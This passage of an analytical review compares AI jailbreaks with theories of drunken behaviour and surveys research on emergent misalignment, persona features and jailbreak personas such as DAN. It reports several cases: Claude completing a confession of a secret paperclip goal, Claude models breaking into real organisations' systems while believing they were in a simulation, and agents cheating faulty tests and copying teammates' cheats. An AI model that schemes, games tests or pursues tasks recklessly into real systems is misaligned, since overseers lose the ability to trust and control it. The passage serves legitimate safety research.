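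The operating system view can allow for restraint without a hidden wish to say what is being held back. Post-training might add something like a filter that blocks certain content whichever character is speaking. An input that got past the filter would produce disinhibition as Woods and Mansfield defined it, because it would activate behavior that is normally suppressed.

Marks and colleagues also consider a model that portrays a whole story rather than a single character. A helpful assistant might turn bad during a conversation without having planned to, much as the hero of *Breaking Bad* does over the series. A user who started such a story could get villainous behavior from an Assistant that had shown no sign of it.

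They don't know which view is right. They expect personas to explain a lot, because a model that can already portray helpful people can satisfy its post-training most easily by portraying one. But networks trained without human examples have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so training can produce goal-directed behavior without any persona. As companies do more post-training, goals that don't come from a persona may become more likely. A jailbreak could therefore reveal nothing about hidden goals in one model but something important about them in a later one.

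### Intoxicating the author

Some jailbreaks are strings of words and symbols with no apparent meaning. Their effect is hard to explain with the persona selection model, because gibberish doesn't seem to be evidence that the Assistant is reckless. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit faults in the language model, which still portrays the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by intoxicating the story's author.

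In this comparison, the author has been drinking and the character has not. If a drunk novelist has a mild clerk punch his boss, readers learn that the novelist was in no state to write, not that the clerk had secretly wanted to do it. A meaningless string therefore acts like a drug in the way the impairment account describes, without revealing a motive.

Other inputs work through their meaning, which makes it probable that the model is now playing a character who would comply. This resembles the script account of drunken behavior, because the model is unimpaired and has interpreted the input as a request for a different kind of character.

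The two processes can also combine. Once a fault has led a model to start complying, ordinary prediction makes further compliance likely, since a character who has begun to help will probably go on helping. In Room's version of the script account, the drug and the learned behavior combine in a similar way.

Models sometimes stop portraying the Assistant altogether, and Marks and colleagues report cases in which the model then produced plausible computer code. If the Assistant were a mask hiding a monster, the monster might have appeared instead.

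### Drink, belief, society and excuse

The closest counterpart to alcohol is an input that disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the input's meaning. The match is imperfect because alcohol reaches the brain through the blood, while a meaningless string and an invitation to play a role both reach the model as text. An experimenter can separate alcohol's effect from the drinker's expectations by giving him vodka and telling him it is tonic. With a model, researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out whether the disruption or the message caused the change. Alcohol also alters the drinker's brain for hours, whereas a jailbreak doesn't change the stored model, and a new conversation starts with the usual Assistant.

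The script account depends on a drinker's belief about the drink and on his alcohol expectancy, and these have closer counterparts in a model. The belief corresponds to some indication that the Assistant is now a character without the usual rules, and the expectancy to an idea, learned from training text, of how such a character behaves. If most stories about AI systems that escape their rules described them as gentle, a jailbroken model might be gentle too. But the drinker's belief is about himself, whereas the model's estimate is about a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that prompting a model into a role mostly changes its words and not what it internally represents as true.

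A model learns how machines misbehave from characters in its training text, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, much as boys on Truk learned the drunken swagger by watching young men. Marks and colleagues call these characters bad role models and want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They also note that writing about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones. Published accounts of jailbreaks could therefore teach later models how a jailbroken model behaves. Those models would then confirm the accounts, as drinkers confirm their society's beliefs about drunkenness in MacAndrew and Edgerton's theory. But society also watches drinkers and ridicules or punishes those who go too far. Training text cannot do that, so post-training is the better counterpart for this role.

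The idea that drunkenness serves as an excuse fits jailbroken models least well. Marks and colleagues describe something similar when they observe that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Drunkenness as "time out" resembles the play because conduct within certain limits counts less against a person's character. But they use the school play to explain what a model learns during training, not why a jailbreak works. A drinker wants an excuse because he will have to face his colleagues the next day, whereas a model in a single conversation has no obvious reputation to protect. Usually the user has the motive, because he wants the forbidden material and can say that it was only a story.

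### Where the parallel breaks down

Much of the debate about alcohol concerns whether drunken misconduct is learned, and the rodent experiments show that alcohol can affect aggression without a learned script. A language model learned both its polite and its cruel behavior from text or from later training, so showing that its bad behavior is learned does not help decide between the release and role-play views. Those views disagree about whether training has given the model a lasting aim of its own that the Assistant's polite behavior normally hides.

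The release account also assumes that people have anger and desire before they start drinking. A language model has no body and no known bodily drives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an actress can draw on anger she has felt, but a model has no such experience. A model could still have other kinds of drives, and they suspect that training produces some very strange ones. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the LLMs people talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". If he is right, a jailbreak could in principle reveal a quasi-desire, but someone would have to show that it existed before the jailbreak.

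A model may also have no sober self to compare with the jailbroken one. The man at the office party had colleagues who had known him sober for years, and the next morning he could think about whether he had meant the insult. The obvious counterpart of his sober self is the Assistant, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as a default persona, but developers produced that persona by further training a base model. The base model is not a better candidate, since it portrays both saints and villains.

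In an exchange that *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes, Chalmers says that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Lindsey, one of the three Anthropic researchers, asks whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines must then be realizing Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the two roles differ in how well they fit the facts. A model playing Kennedy cannot sign a check or telephone his wife, and it knows programming languages that Kennedy did not, whereas a model playing the Assistant expects users and computer tools and finds them. If this is right, the Assistant is the most accurate picture a model has of itself. A jailbreak that replaced it with a supervillain would make that picture less accurate, rather than revealing the model's true self as *in vino veritas* would suggest.

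Philosophers also disagree about what in an AI system would have a mind, if anything does. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates, including the model as it runs in a single conversation. If the mind belongs to that, a jailbreak changes the character of an existing mind, much as drinking changes a person. They also take seriously the idea that minds belong to particular personas, partly because a jailbroken model can behave as though it had suddenly acquired a new character. On that view, a jailbreak replaces one mind with another, so threats made after the jailbreak do not show what the original mind wanted.

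In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the character's mind in the exchange between the user and the model. They compare this exchange to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two players speak for a queen and a bard. The queen and the bard have no minds of their own, because the players' minds explain everything that happens. They argue that this simpler explanation is not available for a chatbot, so its character may really have beliefs and desires. A jailbroken character could then have real hostile desires that had never been hidden, because the user and the model had only just created them.

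## Experiments on whether unrestrained AI behavior is a learned role

Researchers have begun to test where a model's unrestrained behavior comes from. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 multiple-choice science questions and told it to end each reply with the letter of its answer. It got 45 right with an ordinary introduction and 10 right with a single sentence suggesting that it had been drinking. Similar sentences about LSD, cocaine and cannabis lowered the score to 19, 21 and 30.

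The model lost most of these points because it didn't finish its answers. Under the alcohol sentence, 60 replies never gave an answer letter, compared with 21 under the ordinary introduction. Doudkin noticed that the reasoning often began correctly and then trailed off. The stored model was the same in every condition and did better once the sentence was removed, so the sentence had not damaged it. Most likely, the model was imitating how drunk people talk, which it had learned from its training text. In terms of the balanced placebo design, this is a placebo condition, because alcohol was mentioned but not given.

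Missing letters explain only part of the "drunk" replies' lower accuracy. Of the 40 "drunk" replies that did give a letter, only 10 were right, about what guessing among four options would give, compared with 45 of the 79 sober ones. The model may have been portraying someone who gets answers wrong. The scoring program may also have made mistakes, because it accepted the first option letter it found, and a rambling reply can easily begin with the word "A".

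People who drink a placebo don't usually perform this much worse. A person in an experiment still wants to do well, whereas the sentence works on a model more like an instruction to play a part. Doudkin's alcohol sentence also set a loose, conversational tone, and the tone may have caused the drop in performance. A prompt that asked for a chatty reply without mentioning drink would have shown how much the idea of drunkenness added.

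Text in a drunken style can also make models more likely to break their safety rules. But a model that rambles when asked to is not showing malice, and researchers have mostly studied the origins of malice in models that started behaving badly during training.

### Learning one bad habit

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which GPT-4o was trained on code with security flaws and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

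Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns called features. They named one feature "toxic persona" because the web text that activated it most was usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behavior. Jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona also activated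 it.

This is good evidence for a learned role, because the same feature links disreputable characters in the training text, jailbreaks and models that turned bad during training. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, for giving bad advice. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes named the role, calling themselves "AntiGPT" or DAN, the character from the 2022 jailbreak.

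*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's existing safety alignment. On this view, which is closer to the release account, the bad behavior was already there and training removed what held it back.

Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never refuse. Before it was trained on bad advice, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment. Its bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice despite its lack of refusals. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model did, even though it had no refusals for the training to weaken.

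A weaker form of the release account is still possible. The helpful-only model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and training on bad advice may have weakened that behavior. When Wang and colleagues trained with rewards instead of examples, the helpful-only models also became considerably more misaligned than safety-trained models, so the restraint from safety training seems to have offered some protection.

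### Where the villain comes from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four smaller models that anyone can download. Training on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the Assistant's identity. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature, which they labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice.

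They also strengthened features picked at random from those the training had shifted most, and the models almost never gave coherent misaligned answers. This counts against a version of the impairment account in which any disturbance of the network would make a model malicious.

Strengthening the features that training had weakened could repair a model. In a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Such expressions are one of the Assistant's mannerisms and do not themselves restrain harmful behavior, so strengthening the feature may have restored the character as a whole.

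Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found many pages about villains and domination, some from fan sites about fictional characters. They could not show that the models had learned the features from such pages, because the companies have not published their training text.

When Vetter and colleagues trained models on these human-written pages, the models often became incoherent but not reliably misaligned. Training on questions and answers that another AI model wrote based on the same pages had a stronger effect, making up to about 10% of the trained models' answers misaligned. Questions and answers based on random pages had less effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training may attach an existing character to the Assistant instead of teaching the model a new one. Unlike a story about a villain,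 a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant. But they did not test question-and-answer pairs written by people, so the AI model's phrasing might matter as much as the format.

### How far a model is from the Assistant

The experiments above all involve training, whereas a jailbreak changes only the text of a conversation. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives a reason to think the two are related. The researchers prompted models to give evil and harmless answers and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. When they added this difference to a model's activity, the model began to talk about unethical acts. Prompts and training could both shift a model in this direction, and the shift appeared before the model began its evil reply.

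*The Assistant Axis* covers many more characters. Its researchers had three models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity in each role. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to it, while bards and ghosts were far away. The researchers found nearly the same pattern in a base model. When they pushed base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often wrote text that described the speaker as a therapist or a consultant. Post-training therefore seems to have started from helpful human characters that the base model could already portray.

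The researchers also tried jailbreaks that told the models to play someone likely to comply, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the harmful question alone. Pushing the models toward the Assistant's end made the jailbreaks much less effective. The models usually still discussed the question but gave a harmless answer.

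The most useful test of the release account compares a model playing an angel with one playing a demon. Both roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. If leaving the Assistant behind simply removed a restraint, the two roles should have led to about the same amount of harm. A supporter of the release account can correctly reply that an angel has restraints of its own, but must then accept that the model's conduct depends on which character it is playing.

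Distance from the Assistant still predicted harm, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of its variation across all roles. Models near the Assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers. Models also drifted away from the Assistant without a jailbreak, especially when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Their distance from it at any moment depended mainly on the user's latest message, much as the Chippewa drinkers dropped their drunken manner when Westermeyer appeared.

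### Paperclips and better role models

If a misbehaving model is playing a role, that role should resemble something in its training text. In one example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and went on to plan how to keep this goal hidden.

An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The researchers had written the start of a confession, so the model had to confess to something. It seems to have supplied what a scheming AI is supposed to want, much as the Teton Sioux boy threw away his hat because he had seen drunks do it. This shows that an AI's confession, the kind of evidence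 the forum reader relied on, is a poor guide to what it wants, though it does not prove that the model had no goals of its own.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further and changed the training text. This is like raising people in societies with different ideas about drunkenness, which no alcohol researcher can do. The team trained four small models from scratch. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

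They then described situations to the models and asked whether an AI assistant would take a good action or a bad one. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

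| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 45% | 40% |
| **Discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad AIs added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good AIs added** | 9% | 6% |

Text about good AIs made a large difference, even in situations that the documents did not cover. Text about bad AIs made a small difference in the first set and none in the second. With two options, random choice would produce the bad one half the time, so the ordinary model was already close to chance. It learned much more about how an AI assistant behaves from the good examples than from the bad ones.

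All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs still chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). But the model trained on extra text about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply followed scripts learned from their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove behavior that already appeared in that text.

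These models could only choose between two options and were far too limited to carry out a plan. The good examples also did not protect them from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues did not report any jailbreaks, so their results do not show whether a model that learned from stories of gentle AIs would still be gentle after being jailbroken.

### The same act with permission

Researchers can give a model something like a time out by changing the request that comes before a bad act. In the original research on emergent misalignment, some models learned to write the same insecure code as the misaligned ones, but for users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on ordinary questions.

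Developers now use this deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting, adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior acceptable or expected. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic training setup. Marks and colleagues explain that when someone has asked for insecure code, writing it is evidence only of helpfulness, rather than of the malice it would otherwise suggest.

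A simple release account does not easily explain this result. If practice at writing bad code weakened a model's restraint, it should do so whatever the user had asked for.

The protection is less complete than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after training it to write insecure code for teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but when they worded the same questions as a request for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, trained in the same way, hardly showed the effect.

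They found a similar split without inoculation when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad answers went beyond poisoned fish, so the model had learned a generally bad character for one kind of occasion. The men Bunzel watched in Guatemala also behaved differently at ceremonies than in taverns.

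But some of the triggers make little sense as social occasions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, paired with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. They often did when told to "never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction but uses similar words. A man who had learned how drunk people behave would not start acting drunk because someone told him to stay sober. The models may have learned the bad character as a role, but they adopted it partly because the new instruction was worded like the one used in training.

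### Traits that appear outside the role

On a pure role-play view, the Assistant's preferences should affect only what the Assistant says and does. Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation. The user will give the Assistant a simple probability problem if a coin lands heads, or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result.

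The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many other versions of the test, it also favored the result tied to the task Claude prefers, including those where that result was tails. The base model usually gave both results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote about the coin, even though the Assistant neither controls the coin nor speaks those lines.

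Marks and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the model the first lines of instructions for producing anthrax, outside any conversation. The model always changed the subject.

Post-training also seems to create some features that base models lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the total. They often concern behavior specific to assistants, such as refusing requests. The percentage may understate their importance, because a few features can have a large effect. Features inherited from the base model may also be easier to interpret than new ones. The method Vetter and colleagues used, for example, shows which existing features training has strengthened or weakened, but cannot detect new ones.

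These results count against the idea that a post-trained model still only predicts text, switching between characters. They also do not support the idea that the polite Assistant hides a malicious agent, because the preference that appeared outside the Assistant's lines was for harmless work. Marks and colleagues think that the model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes.

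### A balanced placebo design for models

None of these experiments separates the effect of losing restraint from the effect of being told that restraint is gone. A version of the balanced placebo design could, as in the following hypothetical study.

Researchers would take two copies of a model and train one of them not to refuse anything. They would tell each copy in half of its conversations that no rules or restrictions apply, and say nothing about rules in the other half. They would then ask harmless questions and count malicious answers. Compliance with harmful requests would not be a useful measure, because the copy trained not to refuse would comply by design.

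| Restraint | Model told | Release view | Role-play view | Impairment view | Nearest existing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left in place** | Nothing | No malice | No malice | No malice | Ordinary GPT-4.1: no sign of misalignment |
| **Left in place** | No restrictions | No malice | Malice, if the model has learned that unrestricted AIs are malicious | No malice | Ordinary GPT-4.1: no sign of misalignment |
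| **Trained away** | Nothing | Malice | No malice | Careless answers without a steady aim | Helpful-only GPT-4o: 7%, in narrow areas |
| **Trained away** | No restrictions | Malice | Malice, on the same condition | Careless answers without a steady aim | None in Wang and colleagues or Dubiński and colleagues |

The GPT-4.1 results come from Dubiński and colleagues, who used statements such as "You don't have to follow any rules," and the GPT-4o result comes from Wang and colleagues. At first sight, the helpful-only model is a problem for the release view, because it no longer refused requests but showed no general malice. GPT-4.1 looks like a problem for the role-play view, because it behaved as usual after being told there were no rules.

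Of the two problems, the one for the role-play view is less serious. Telling a model that there are no restrictions is like telling a man that his tonic contains vodka without knowing what he thinks vodka does. Giancola made the same objection to placebo experiments that ignored people's alcohol expectancies. The jailbreaks in *The Assistant Axis* supplied a character as well as permission, and they worked most of the time, although the researchers were asking for harmful answers. A better experiment would first have the model describe unrestricted AIs and then check whether its behavior matches the description.

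The existing results also come from different models, questions and scoring rules, so researchers cannot subtract one from another as they do in the human design. Without the last row, they cannot calculate the interaction. Some models that Dubiński and colleagues inoculated come close to filling that row, because innocent instructions such as a request for honesty brought out their misalignment. But those models had been trained on insecure code, not just stripped of their refusals.

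The design would have its own version of the antiplacebo problem, because training a model to answer every request may also teach it that the Assistant is a reckless character. The training would then supply a role as well as remove the restraint. Researchers could partly avoid this by weakening the model's refusal features while it is running, which would give it no examples to learn from. They would still have to check that the model's own unusual answers did not prompt it to take on a different role.

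### Models that thought nothing was real

A model's beliefs about its situation can affect its behavior even when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude models practice breaking into computer systems. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In a few cases this was false because someone had set up the test environment incorrectly, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents in July, and the company later found a fourth.

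According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup and on the models' mistaken belief that their targets were simulated. If that were the whole explanation, the models would be like an actor who stabs a colleague with a real knife that he has good reason to think is a prop.

In September, Anthropic revised this view and judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt to hide what they had done. Their false belief that the surroundings weren't real had given them a kind of time out, but they also held on to it despite the evidence. They seem to have given the task more weight than the signs of danger, which fits the impairment account fairly well and does not look like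 the release of a hidden wish to do harm.

These incidents were not jailbreaks, because nobody tried to get around the models' refusals. The testers had assigned the break-ins and would have counted the same actions as a success if the target had been simulated.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Drinkers learn what is acceptable partly from how other people behave, and something similar can happen among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test of their code was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

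Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated. The rule against cheating had not changed, but the sentence suggested that nobody would enforce it.

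Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating, which suggests that the agents weren't treating acceptance as an excuse. Seeing how a teammate had solved the problem may have mattered more than seeing whether the cheat was accepted.

Nobody jailbroke these agents either. No user asked them to cheat or assigned them a character, and their instructions prohibited cheating. They picked up the local norm from one sentence and a list of their teammates' work, so a model can learn bad conduct from its surroundings without playing a villain.
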